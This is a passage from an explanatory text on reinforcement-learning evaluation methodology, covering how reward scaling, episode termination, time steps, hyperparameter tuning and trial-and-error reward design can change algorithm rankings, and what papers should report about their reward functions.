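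Evaluation has to use the original rewards. Suppose policy A has a raw return of 5,000 and policy B has 3,000. If A's program divides rewards by 500 and B's by 100, the logged returns are 10 for A and 30 for B, so B appears better. Clipping rewards can cause the same error, making an agent that collects ten 1-point items appear to beat one that collects two 50-point items. The program should therefore record each reward before any scaling or clipping and calculate all final scores from that record.

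## Testing whether a ranking holds under other settings

Two widely used collections of test tasks, OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, include the one-legged robot Hopper, and their versions look much the same. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) found that algorithms don't rank in the same order on the two versions.

The study trained soft actor-critic (SAC) and two algorithms that also learn a model of the environment, MBPO and ALM, with 30 random seeds each. On the Gym version, MBPO and ALM matched or beat SAC. On the Control Suite version, SAC struggled, but MBPO and ALM earned no reward. A researcher who tested on only one version might therefore conclude that learning a model helps on this robot, or the opposite, depending on the version used. Neither conclusion holds in general, because TD-MPC2, which also learns a model, does well on the Control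 Suite version.

Gym and the Control Suite handle falls differently. A Gym episode ends when the robot topples, but in the Control Suite the robot lies on the ground and earns nothing until step 1,000. To test whether this difference mattered, Voelcker and colleagues added a third version, the Gym task without early termination. SAC and ALM earned about as much on it as on the original Gym task, while MBPO did worse. The missing termination may explain part of MBPO's failure on the Control Suite, but not ALM's.

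The fourth algorithm, DIAYN, learns without a task reward. It trains a set of skills and rewards each one for being easy to tell apart from the others. In its original paper, which used early termination, the robot learned a variety of hopping movements. On the Control Suite version, it learned to freeze in different poses, and almost all the skills shown reached their final pose within 50 to 100 steps. A frozen pose is easy to recognise, and without early termination the robot can hold one on the ground for the rest of the episode. Voelcker and colleagues ran their own DIAYN program only on the Control Suite version and compared it with the published results, so differences between the programs may also have contributed.

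The Control Suite robot also has an extra body part and joint, different observations and actions, and a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. The experiment therefore shows that the ranking doesn't carry over, but not which difference is the cause. To find that out, an experimenter has to change one setting at a time on the same robot.

### Scoring finished policies again

The test needs a performance metric that keeps the same definition while the other settings vary. Returns could not be that metric in the Hopper study, because the two versions calculate reward differently. The distance covered in ten seconds and the number of falls would have been comparable across both versions. For a driving task, the metrics could be the share of trips completed and collisions per kilometre.

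If a paper ranks policies by return, the ranking is worth testing under other reward weights. The experimenter can do this without any new training if the program stored each reward term separately at every step.

Suppose two walking policies have these averages over their stored episodes:

| Policy | Distance | Energy | Falls per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m | 10 units | 0.20 |
| B | 34 m | 8 units | 0.05 |

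The return is distance − 0.5 × energy − c × falls, where c is the fall penalty. With c = 10, A scores 33 and B scores 29.5. With c = 50, A scores 25 and B scores 27.5. The order changes at c = 33.3, so a ranking measured at c = 30 is much more fragile than one measured at c = 10.

The experimenter can test shorter scoring windows by cutting the stored episodes, and stricter termination conditions by cutting each episode at the first step that meets them. Cutting doesn't work for a policy that observes the remaining time, because it would have acted differently under a shorter deadline. Longer windows require new episodes, because the stored ones don't include what the robot would have done after the recording stopped. Recording the longest window of interest from the start therefore saves effort.

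Re-scoring evaluates only the policies that already exist. Algorithms A and B were trained under a particular fall penalty, and both might have learned more careful policies under a higher one. To compare the algorithms under the new penalty, the experimenter has to train them again.

| Setting | Work required |
|---|---|
| Reward weights or discount factor in the score | Recalculate from stored episodes |
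| Shorter scoring window, stricter termination | Cut stored episodes |
| Longer scoring window | Run the finished policies again |
| Time-step length | Retrain |
| Reward scale during training | Retrain |
| Reward weights, discount factor or episode limit during training | Retrain |

Suppose algorithm A ranks above algorithm B under the original settings. If a higher fall penalty reverses the order, the new ranking may be correct for a different task, and the paper can report the penalty at which the order changes. A reversal caused by a different reward scale usually shows only that at least one algorithm learns badly at some scales. Before testing another step length, the experimenter should convert the running rewards, discount factor and episode limits to match it.

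The test should use values that another competent researcher might have chosen. Step lengths of 50, 100 and 200 ms are a reasonable set for many robots. A 5-second step would probably reverse the ranking, but it isn't a serious alternative because the robot couldn't react for five seconds at a time.

### Fixed or retuned hyperparameters

Hyperparameters are settings of the learning algorithm, such as learning rate and batch size. When the task changes, the experimenter can keep the old values or search for new ones.

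Testing with fixed hyperparameters shows how a published program performs when someone applies it to a slightly different task. Many users do this, so the result is useful even when the program fails. Retuning the hyperparameters shows which algorithm is better suited to the new task after equal tuning. An algorithm that ranks below another with fixed hyperparameters can rank above it after retuning.

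Voelcker and colleagues mostly tested the first case, using the same hyperparameters on every version. They took these values from the original papers or standard programs. All the algorithms were first tested on the Gym version, so the values had been chosen for it. Moderate retuning on the Control Suite version didn't make MBPO or ALM perform well, so poor hyperparameters are a less likely explanation, though a larger search might have found better ones.

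When the step length changes, "fixed hyperparameters" is ambiguous, because a batch can keep either the same number of decisions or the same length in seconds. A paper that reports fixed hyperparameters should state which it means.

### What the runs cost

Suppose an experimenter wants to compare two algorithms with ten seeds each, and to try three values of the step length, the reward scale and the episode limit in training. A full grid contains every combination:

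3 × 3 × 3 combinations × 2 algorithms × 10 seeds = 540 runs.

Changing one setting at a time requires the base case and two alternatives for each of the three settings:

(1 + 3 × 2) cases × 2 algorithms × 10 seeds = 140 runs.

Retuning takes far more runs than the final comparisons. If the experimenter tries 20 hyperparameter combinations with three seeds each for both algorithms in each case, the seven cases need 840 tuning runs before the 140 final runs, and the full grid needs 3,240 before its 540.

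Changing one setting at a time misses reversals that appear only when two settings change together. The gap in value between a good and a bad action shrinks with both the step length and the reward scale. Suppose the gap is 1 point in the base case and algorithm A's value estimates are wrong by about 0.1, whatever the settings. If the steps become five times shorter or the rewards five times smaller, the gap falls to 0.2, and A can still tell the actions apart. If both happen, the gap falls to 0.04, which is smaller than A's errors, so A can no longer reliably tell them apart.

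A sensible compromise is to change one setting at a time and then add the few combinations that seem risky on theoretical grounds, each of which requires 20 more runs in this example. One candidate is short time steps with small rewards. Another is a short training episode with a discount factor close to 1, if there is any doubt about how the program handles timeouts.

### Deciding whether a reversal is real

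Two averages are almost never equal, so two similar algorithms will often change order between settings by chance. The important quantities are the difference between the algorithms in each setting and the uncertainty of that difference.

Suppose A and B are trained walking robots, the metric is the distance covered in a minute, and the standard deviation between training runs is 12 m for both. With n runs per algorithm, an approximate 95 per cent interval for the difference is

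(mean of A − mean of B) ± t × √(12²/n + 12²/n),

where t is 2.10 for ten runs each and 2.00 for 30. The table shows the intervals for both sample sizes, assuming that the means stay the same.

| Step length | A | B | A − B, 10 runs each | A − B, 30 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 70 m | 60 m | 10 (−1.3 to 21.3) | 10 (3.8 to 16.2) |
| 50 ms | 58 m | 65 m | −7 (−18.3 to 4.3) | −7 (−13.2 to −0.8) |

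With ten runs, A has the higher average at one step length and B at the other, but both intervals for the difference between them include zero. The data are therefore compatible with either A or B leading at both step lengths. With 30 runs, one interval lies entirely above zero and the other entirely below, which is good evidence that the ranking reverses.

In the ten-run experiment, A's lead changed by 17 m between the two step lengths, and the interval for that change is 1.6 to 32.4 m. The step length therefore probably affects the two algorithms differently, though it's unclear which one is better at either length. A paper could report that the gap between the algorithms depends on step length, but not that their ranking reverses.

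Many papers show a separate interval for each algorithm and leave readers to check whether the intervals overlap. This check can miss a real difference. At 50 ms with 30 runs, A's interval is 53.5 to 62.5 m and B's is 60.5 to 69.5 m. These overlap, but the interval for the difference excludes zero.

Here, n is the number of training runs, not test episodes. Treating a hundred episodes from one trained policy as a hundred independent results would make the interval far too narrow.

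Training results are often lopsided, with most runs succeeding and a few failing completely, so it helps that the bootstrap doesn't assume a bell curve. The program picks ten results at random from A's ten runs, allowing repeats, does the same for B, and records the difference in means. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95 per cent of these differences form the interval. Voelcker and colleagues used 5,000 repetitions for each algorithm's mean. The bootstrap is still unreliable with only ten runs, because it can't account for a kind of failure that didn't occur in them.

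If two runs share something that affects both results, such as the same sequence of goals, the experimenter can subtract one result from the other and calculate the interval from these paired differences. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) does this when it compares two ways of dividing a fixed number of trials into rounds. The mean difference in success rate was −0.01, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.01. This interval makes a gap of more than three percentage points unlikely, which is more informative than "no significant difference", since that phrase could also describe a wide interval around zero.

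Testing many settings also produces false alarms. If two algorithms perform equally in seven independent cases, the chance that at least one 95 per cent interval for their difference excludes zero is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 per cent. The simplest safeguard is to repeat any case that shows a reversal, using new seeds, and base the conclusion on the new runs alone.

### Measuring the need for tuning

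Fixed and retuned results can be combined into one measure of how much an algorithm depends on tuning. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* defines it as

sensitivity = average score with the best hyperparameters for each task − average score with the best single set for all tasks.

The same calculation works for several versions of one task. Suppose an algorithm with two possible learning rates has these success rates:

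| Learning rate | 100 ms steps | 50 ms steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Choosing the better rate for each step length gives an average success rate of 0.85. The best single rate for all step lengths is 0.0001, which gives an average of 0.65. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.20, which is how much success rate someone loses if they can't retune when the step length changes.

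Success rates are already on a common scale, but returns from different tasks are not. The study therefore rescales each return by subtracting the 5th percentile of all scores on that task and dividing by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles. It measures performance as the average return during training, so an algorithm that learns slowly scores lower than a faster one even if both reach the same final level.

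The experiment compared plain PPO with six normalisation variants on five simulated robots. It ran each version 200 times on each task with each of 625 combinations of four hyperparameters, for more than 4.3 million runs in all. No variant both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. All three ways of normalising the advantages raised both the score and the sensitivity, and for two of them the sensitivity rose by more. On these tasks, the methods made retuning more important, although people often use them to avoid it.

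The order of plain PPO and one of the variants also changed with the number of hyperparameters that the researchers tuned separately for each task. The study therefore adds a second measure, the smallest number of hyperparameters that must be tuned for each task to reach 95 per cent of the fully tuned score. Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity even if one needs only its learning rate tuned carefully and the other needs every hyperparameter tuned carefully.

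Both measures depend on the choice of tasks and hyperparameter grid. Adding easy tasks on which every hyperparameter combination works makes an algorithm look less sensitive, although rescaling the scores partly offsets this. The results changed little when the researchers left out any one of the five tasks, but all five involved similar simulated robots. The researchers also excluded combinations that diverged in more than 10 per cent of runs and averaged the rest over only the runs that didn't diverge, so divergence in up to 10 per cent of runs didn't lower an algorithm's score.

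The measure tends to come out too high when each combination has only a few seeds. Picking the best of many combinations favours those that scored well by chance, and this effect is stronger when picking separately for each task than when picking once for all tasks. Scoring the chosen combinations on new seeds reduces this bias.

### Rewards tuned on one algorithm

Researchers can also tune the reward function, though they seldom count this as tuning. Knox and colleagues asked the researchers behind the driving papers they reviewed how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams that described their process had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of reward terms, trained an agent, looked at how it drove, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

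Tuning a reward while watching one algorithm gives that algorithm an advantage. If a team develops algorithm A and adjusts the reward whenever A fails to learn, the final reward weights are chosen to help A. When the team later trains algorithm B on the same reward, A may do better only because of that help. Training length can have a similar effect, since designers probably try out rewards in short runs and then train much longer with the one they keep.

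The same problem affects ablation studies, in which researchers remove one part of an algorithm to see whether performance drops. If they tuned the reward with that part in place, performance may drop even when the part is of no general use.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured how much a reward function's success depends on the learner. Their small grid world has food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, becomes thirsty with 10 per cent probability at each step, and has 200 steps. The performance metric is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

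The researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such functions, ten agents for each, and ranked the functions by the metric. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. Kendall's rank correlation between the original and new rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, on a scale where 1 means identical orders, 0 unrelated orders and −1 opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.12 means the two rankings agree on 56 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

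Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best under a given reward, so those results reflect both a change of task and a change in learning. The correlation was just as low, at 0.11, across learning rates, which don't affect which policy is best. Chance probably lowered all these figures somewhat, because ten agents per reward function give only a rough ranking.

A repeat with 1,000 agents is firmer evidence. The reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over all of training, the agents averaged about 6 steps without hunger per episode with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 47 with a discount factor of 0.8.

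The researchers compared algorithms using 107 reward functions written by people, all of which favoured the right behaviour at least when food and water were close together. The rankings under PPO and A2C had a correlation of 0.25, the highest of any pair. The correlations for the other five pairs were between −0.08 and 0.13.

With one of the 107 functions, DDQN went about 46 steps per episode without hunger and A2C practically none. The researchers chose this function for its large gap and ran it 30 more times, which gave averages of about 28 and 3. The gap was still large but had shrunk by nearly half, as often happens when someone selects the most extreme of many results.

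### How experts choose rewards

The 107 functions came from a study by Booth and colleagues, who gave 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning an hour to train the best agent they could on this task. The participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its hyperparameters, and could earn a bonus by placing in the top ten. They tried about four reward functions each, on average. All but one participant added hints to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain metric.

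Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted. The study counted a participant as overfitting if, with at least one of three standard algorithms, a function they had rejected gave at least 4 more steps without hunger per episode than the one they submitted. One participant rejected a function that gave DDQN about 28 such steps per episode and submitted one that gave it 0.2. The submitted function's reward values were up to 150 times larger than the rejected function's, so the reward scale may have caused part of that failure.

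The definition of overfitting is fairly broad, since a participant who chose well for PPO could still count as overfitting because of a result with A2C. But a later researcher faces this situation when comparing A2C with PPO on somebody else's reward.

Fifty-three per cent of the participants submitted a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour in at least one layout. A typical mistake was to give points for being hungry but not thirsty, which seems reasonable because the agent has to drink before it can eat. One participant gave 0.5 points for this state and 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty. When the food was far away, the best policy under this reward was to stay by the water and collect the 0.5 points.

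Most participants said they rated how good each situation was, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. Adding up the rewards for a few imagined episodes would catch this mistake, as it does when a car earns more by parking or crashing.

The study used a single small task, and 29 of its 30 participants were students, including seven undergraduates. Experienced engineers might do better, though designing rewards for a real robot task can go wrong in many more ways than choosing four numbers. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92 per cent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function, so the practice is not limited to newcomers under time pressure.

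### Automated reward design

Language models can now go through the same trial and error. In the experiments of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a model usually writes code for eight reward functions, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and the model revises the code after seeing the results. Five rounds produce 40 policies, about ten times as many attempts as the participants in the grid-world study made. In one round on a button-pressing task, the best of the eight functions produced a policy that succeeded 89 per cent of the time and the worst produced one that never succeeded, although the algorithm and the amount of training were the same.

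The study keeps the score separate from the rewards being tested. The researchers never show the model the reward function that comes with the task, and they judge all policies for a task by the same benchmark score.

The study doesn't show whether the resulting rewards would suit another learner, because it used one fixed learning algorithm for each collection of tasks, such as PPO for the robot-arm tasks. The researchers deliberately chose a modest PPO set-up there because a stronger learner solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward, which would hide the differences between rewards. Rewards that rank differently with one learner can therefore tie with a better one, and a search over 40 candidates could easily find a reward that suits the weaknesses of one algorithm.

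Improvements to the search also often failed to carry over. The researchers tested 30 design choices, many from earlier papers, across nine tasks and several search methods, and only four clearly helped. They also developed two methods, partly by watching scores on a few tasks. These methods ranked first and second overall, and the order held when the researchers left out the seven tasks used during development. Anyone who tunes a reward can do the same check by setting aside some tasks, layouts or starting positions until the end.

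### When changing the reward is justified

Knox and colleagues accept some trial and error. They allow it for shaping rewards, which are part of the solution, as long as the true reward stays separate. They also allow it when watching a trained agent changes the designer's understanding of the task.

The second case matters because nobody can foresee every behaviour. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated assistive robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A designer who had specified only contact with the right spot would learn that the task also includes a limit on force. It would be a mistake to leave the reward unchanged just to keep the procedure clean.

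The reason for such a change should make sense to someone who doesn't know which algorithm produced the behaviour, as "the robot must not hurt the patient" does. "The agent learns faster with a larger bonus for approaching the arm" fails this test because it describes a particular learner's difficulty. That bonus can go into the training reward, which can differ between algorithms.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once as part of the task and once as a hyperparameter. The task reward is the same for all algorithms and is used to score them. Each algorithm can then train on whatever reward suits it, provided that all of them get the same number of attempts to find one.

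If a team has already tuned a training reward on one algorithm, it can measure the resulting advantage by tuning another reward on the competitor and training both algorithms on both. Suppose the success rates are:

| Algorithm | Reward tuned on A | Reward tuned on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 65% | 82% |

A leads by 15 percentage points when both algorithms use A's reward, and B leads by 22 when both use B's. When each uses its own reward, they are nearly tied at 80 and 82 per cent. With ten seeds, the test takes 40 training runs, plus the search for B's reward.

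Correcting the task reward needs more care, because the designer usually notices the need for a correction while watching one algorithm. If the designer watches only algorithm A's policies, they will close the loopholes that A finds and leave open those that only algorithm B finds, and B may then earn a high return for unwanted behaviour. The designer should therefore watch policies from every algorithm before settling the task reward, then retrain all the algorithms on the corrected version with new seeds.

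## Reporting the reward design

Knox and colleagues checked ten papers on autonomous driving for descriptions of the reward function, the discount factor, the termination conditions and the time-step length. Only one paper described all four thoroughly, the 2018 paper by Liang and colleagues on a driving system called CIRL. Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers behind the other nine.

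A reward function can be fully described and still be bad. CIRL's, for example, is one of the seven that rank a crash above staying parked. Readers can discover this from the paper because the description is complete, though they need to make a few assumptions about the trip.

Even after this correspondence, Knox and colleagues rarely knew how a program treated timeouts. They suspect that most of the limits exist only to make training feasible, and that most programs rightly don't count a timeout as a termination. LeTS-Drive, the system that drives through crowds, left entire episodes out of its value updates if they reached 120 seconds, which made its value estimates somewhat optimistic.

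Reporting in other fields has similar gaps. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. Only 27 fully defined the states, actions, rewards and transitions of their task. Ten left the reward function unclear, and 18 left the transitions unclear. The review counts the conditions that end an episode as part of the transitions. It didn't check for the discount factor or the time-step length, so a paper could count as complete without them.

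Missing details also make failed replications hard to interpret. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports an attempt to repeat the robot experiments of Mahmood and colleagues. The researchers asked the original study's lead author several times for missing hyperparameters and the program, but he couldn't share the program for legal reasons. In 55 of 60 tests, they rejected the hypothesis that a single new run could do at least as well as the published average. Without the original program, it is hard to tell whether differences in the set-up explain this.

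### What to state, and why

| What to state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Every reward term, with its formula and unit | A weight means nothing without the unit of the quantity it multiplies |
| Whether each term applies per step, per second, per metre or per event | Running rewards have to change with the step length, and event rewards don't |
| Scaling and clipping, in the order in which the program applies them | Clipping changes the task, and scaled returns from different programs aren't comparable |
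| Time-step length, action repeat and the simulator's own step | Together they give the number of decisions and rewards per second |
| Discount factor in training and in scoring, with the interval it covers | The same γ gives a longer horizon in seconds when the steps are longer |
| Termination conditions | Ending an episode also takes away all later rewards |
| Episode limit in training and in scoring | The limit sets the score of doing nothing and can decide between a fast, fragile policy and a steady one |
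| What the learner does at a timeout | A learner that counts timeouts as terminations undervalues staying in operation |

A reader who wants to recompute the scores of finished policies needs the reward terms, the time step, the termination conditions, and the episode limit and discount factor used in scoring. The remaining items affect only how well an algorithm learns, but a reader also needs them to repeat the training.

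The first CARLA paper shows why units matter. Its reward function gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the increase in collision damage. Knox and colleagues list damage on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, the worst possible crash cancels the reward for only 0.02 millimetres of progress. If the simulator used a unit in which a serious crash measures 100,000, that crash would lose the agent 2 points.

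A paper should also state whether its scores come from training or from separate test episodes. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* warns against using scores from test episodes to draw conclusions about performance during learning. An agent can explore recklessly in training without lowering its test score, even though such exploration would do harm on a real robot.

If a task gives a reward only at the goal and the return is undiscounted, an agent that reaches the goal in 10 steps gets the same return as one that takes 10,000. A report on such a task needs to give the number of steps as well as the return.

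### How the reward came about

The reward function in a paper is usually the last of several versions, and the earlier ones help readers judge whether the final one favours one algorithm. A description of the reward design should begin with the intended outcome in plain words, such as "reach the end of the road quickly without leaving the lane", so that readers can compare the reward function with it.

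Papers should report the task reward and any shaping reward separately. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 driving papers they surveyed used shaping rewards. Of the eight papers they examined in detail, none separated the shaping reward from the task reward. Two acknowledged using shaping rewards, but only the race-driving paper by Jaritz and colleagues discussed a drawback. Its cars didn't take the best line through bends, partly because the reward pulled them towards the middle of the track.

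Knox and colleagues recommend reporting both the return from the task reward alone and the return that includes the hints. If the return with hints rises during training while the task return falls, the agent is probably collecting hints instead of doing the task. If both returns stay well below those of a simple hand-written policy, the learning algorithm is the more likely cause.

The paper should then list each version of the reward that the team tried, why they changed it, which algorithm they tested it on and how long the trial runs were. Knox and colleagues suspect trial and error whenever a paper presents a reward function without explaining where it came from. If the team tried ten versions on one algorithm and none on its competitor, readers would have good reason to doubt a narrow win by the first.

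Finally, the paper should list the settings that changed the ranking, with the value at which the order switched, and the tested settings that left the ranking the same. If it reports only the reversals, readers can't tell how many settings the team tested.

### A completed report

Suppose a team compares PPO with soft actor-critic (SAC) on a task where a simulated car has to follow 1 km of winding road without leaving its lane. All details and results below are invented.

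| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended outcome | Reach the end of the road quickly without crossing a lane marking |
| Simulator and start | Version 2.3, default settings; car at rest in the centre of the lane |
| Task reward | +0.1 points per metre of progress along the lane; −0.5 points per second; +20 once on arrival; −2,000 once when a wheel crosses a lane marking |
| Shaping reward (training only) | −1 point per second for each metre between the car and the lane centre; not potential-based, so it can change the best policy |
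| Scaling and clipping | Training multiplies every reward by 0.01; no clipping; scores use the original rewards |
| Time step | 100 ms per decision; each action lasts for ten physics steps of 10 ms |
| Discount factor | 0.99 per decision in training; none in scoring |
| Termination | Arrival, or a wheel across a lane marking |
| Episode limit | 100 s (1,000 decisions) in training; 200 s (2,000 decisions) in scoring |
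| Timeouts | The learner bootstraps from the last state before the reset; in scoring, the sum stops with no extra penalty |
| Accepted risk | Driving and standing still tie at about one lane departure per 10 km |
| Reward versions | 1: no shaping; the car rarely reached the first bend. 2: shaping weight of 5; the car crawled along the centre. 3: shaping weight of 1. 4: lane penalty up from 200 to 2,000, because policies from both algorithms took too many risks in bends |
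| Trials | 2 million decisions each; versions 1 to 3 on PPO first, then the same three on SAC, which also did best with a weight of 1 |
| Final training | 10 million decisions; 20 new seeds per algorithm on version 4 |
| Average task return | PPO 70, SAC 63; difference 7 (95 per cent interval 2 to 12) |
| Average return with shaping | PPO 62, SAC 43 |
| Successful trips | PPO 99 per cent, with an average task return of 91; SAC 98.5 per cent, with 94; failed trips average −1,960 for both |
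| Tests of the ranking | SAC ranks first if the lane penalty is below 540; no clear leader after retraining with 50 ms steps; same order with scoring limits of 100 and 400 s |

The entry on successful trips lets a reader check the reversal. SAC drives faster but leaves the lane more often, so a low enough penalty puts it first. With a penalty of c, a failed trip averages 40 − c, and the expected task returns are

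PPO: 0.99 × 91 + 0.01 × (40 − c) = 90.49 − 0.01c

SAC: 0.985 × 94 + 0.015 × (40 − c) = 93.19 − 0.015c.

The two are equal at c = 540, for the finished policies without retraining.

### Three returns from the report

With the report in hand, a reader can calculate the return of any trip from its distance, its duration and the car's average distance from the lane centre. Consider three:

- a fast trip that takes 50 seconds and cuts the bends, on average 0.5 m from the centre
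- a centred trip that takes 60 seconds, on average 0.1 m from the centre
- a failed trip that leaves the lane after 600 m and 30 seconds, on average 0.5 m from the centre

| | Fast | Centred | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Time | −25 | −30 | −15 |
| Arrival or lane departure | 20 | 20 | −2,000 |
| **Task return** | **95** | **90** | **−1,955** |
| Shaping | −25 | −6 | −15 |
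| **Return with shaping** | **70** | **84** | **−1,970** |

The task reward ranks the fast trip first, but the shaping reward puts the centred trip ahead, and it stays ahead after discounting. At constant speed and distance from the centre, the discounted training returns before scaling are about 10.1 for the fast trip and 10.7 for the centred one. A learner that optimises its training reward well would therefore drive more slowly than the task reward favours, a problem that Jaritz and colleagues noticed in their racing cars. Readers would miss this problem if a paper printed only the combined reward function.

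Leaving out a few words would have prevented a correct calculation. If the shaping entry omitted "per second", a reader might subtract the penalty at every decision and get −250 for the fast trip instead of −25. Without the scoring limit, a reader could not calculate the return of a car that never moves, which is −100 in scoring but −50 under the training limit.

### Checklists and Reward Reports

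Several formats already exist for documenting experiments, and conference checklists are the most widely used. *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020) calls for a clear description of the mathematical setting and a link to the dataset or simulation environment. According to *Open RL Benchmark* (2024), a collection of recorded training runs, the NeurIPS machine-learning conference has requested a reproducibility checklist since 2019.

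For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS rejects papers that lack the checklist without reviewing them. Four of the checklist's 16 questions are relevant to reward design. One asks whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce the main results. Another asks for all training and test details "necessary to understand the results", such as data splits, hyperparameters and the optimiser. A question on computing resources asks whether the project needed more computation than the paper reports, such as for failed experiments, which could include discarded reward functions. A question on licences asks for the version of any existing code or data, which would cover a simulator.

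None of the questions mentions rewards, discount factors, time-step lengths or episode limits. An author can list the hyperparameters and optimiser, truthfully answer "yes", and still leave out the episode limit used in scoring.

Authors must complete the checklist, but they use it in different ways. *Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) answers the reproducibility question by pointing to an appendix with the rewards, trajectory lengths and other settings. *DyJR* (2026), a paper on training with automatically checkable rewards, answers "no" to the question on experimental details and acknowledges that it doesn't fully document some details of its side studies, including the entropy coefficient. This disclosure is useful because the coefficient can affect which policy is best. Two papers can't show whether the checklist has made reward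 descriptions more complete overall.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document about what a system optimises. The document has six sections: system details, optimisation intent, institutional interface, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. In it, designers state which performance metrics are in the reward and which they used only for tuning, how they chose the scaling of several terms, whether they tried other algorithms, and which implementation tricks have a surprisingly strong effect. A changelog records each later change and its reason.

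The format asks about the planning horizon, but no question explicitly covers the discount factor, the time-step length, the termination conditions or the treatment of timeouts. Someone could answer every question without giving readers enough information to calculate a return. The omission makes sense because Gilbert and colleagues designed the format mainly for deployed systems that change over time and affect people outside the design team. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), an earlier policy paper on the idea, gives certification of such systems as the long-term goal.

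There is some evidence that people use the Reward Reports format, though it doesn't show that research teams use it in ordinary experiments. Gilbert and colleagues, who invented the format, wrote example reports for four systems: the chatbot BlenderBot 3, the game-playing program MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and the traffic-control project Flow. They corresponded with BlenderBot 3's designers for the report on that system. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* teaches the format to students. The team acknowledges on the Reward Reports website that many questions remain about how the format applies to different uses of reinforcement learning.

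*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) addresses reward terms more directly. It recommends an "evidence card" that lists every reward component with its scale and timing, all constraints, and the people who helped choose them. It also recommends testing how the results respond to changes in the reward.

The appendix in which Knox and colleagues describe the ten driving tasks may be the best model for the technical half of a report. Each entry gives the reward function, time-step length, discount factor, time limit and termination conditions, usually in less than half a page. A research team could add a line on timeouts and the design questions from Reward Reports to this layout, and refer to the result in its conference checklist.

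### When the benchmark is a standard one

The name of a well-known benchmark does not fully specify the task, because researchers run different versions with different options. Switching between the two common versions of Hopper can reverse a ranking, and cart-pole has had episode limits of both 200 and 500 steps.

The Atari games have the same problem, even though the games never change. In many of them the player has several lives, and a library can end the episode either when the player loses one life or when the game is over. Castro found that ending the episode when a life is lost can greatly affect DQN's performance. This setting is off by default in Gymnasium and Dopamine, another research library, and on by default in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3. Two teams that both write "Atari, default settings" may therefore have trained on different tasks.

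Ending an episode at each lost life can also distort the scores directly. If an agent collects 100 points with each of three lives, its return is 300 when an episode covers the whole game. If the program records each life as a separate episode, the average return is 100.

Castro lists other choices that a benchmark's name does not specify. Many programs begin each episode with a random number of idle actions, usually up to 30. Some games run with a reduced set of joystick actions. In the 2013 paper that introduced the benchmark, each action lasted five frames, whereas most researchers now use four. The choice of games can also change whether DQN or its successor Rainbow has the higher average score.

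If a team uses a published environment without changes, it can give the exact identifier and library version instead of copying out the reward function. It should still list every option and wrapper that differs from the defaults, because wrappers can clip rewards, repeat actions or impose a time limit. The training discount factor and the treatment of timeouts are usually set in the learning program, so the benchmark name does not specify them.

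### When space is short

A full specification can go in an appendix, where it doesn't take space from the results. The NeurIPS 2026 rules allow nine pages of content, but references, the checklist and technical appendices don't count towards the limit, and appendices can be any length. *SoK* also recommends an appendix when the main text has no room for the full task definition.

An appendix can't carry everything, however. NeurIPS treats it as optional reading for reviewers and requires the paper to make sense without it. The main text should therefore contain whatever a reader needs to interpret the ranking, which can be short:

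"The car acts every 100 ms. We score each policy by its undiscounted task return over at most 200 s. Crossing a lane marking subtracts 2,000 points from the return and ends the episode. PPO ranks above SAC unless this penalty is below 540 points."

The full table can go in the appendix. For a larger experiment, the program can record most of the technical entries itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends saving a manifest file with every run. The manifest lists the versions of the code, environment and simulator, the configuration with any changes to it, the random seeds and the evaluation scripts. If the program reads the time step, discount factor and episode limits from that configuration, the published values will match those used in the run.

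Releasing the code helps for the same reason, and it shows what the experiment did if the text describes it incorrectly. But a reader may have to trace a reward through the simulator, two wrappers and the learning library to find out whether a penalty applies once or at every step. The researchers who wrote the code can explain that in a few words. The code also doesn't record why the team increased a penalty, or how many reward functions they rejected first.
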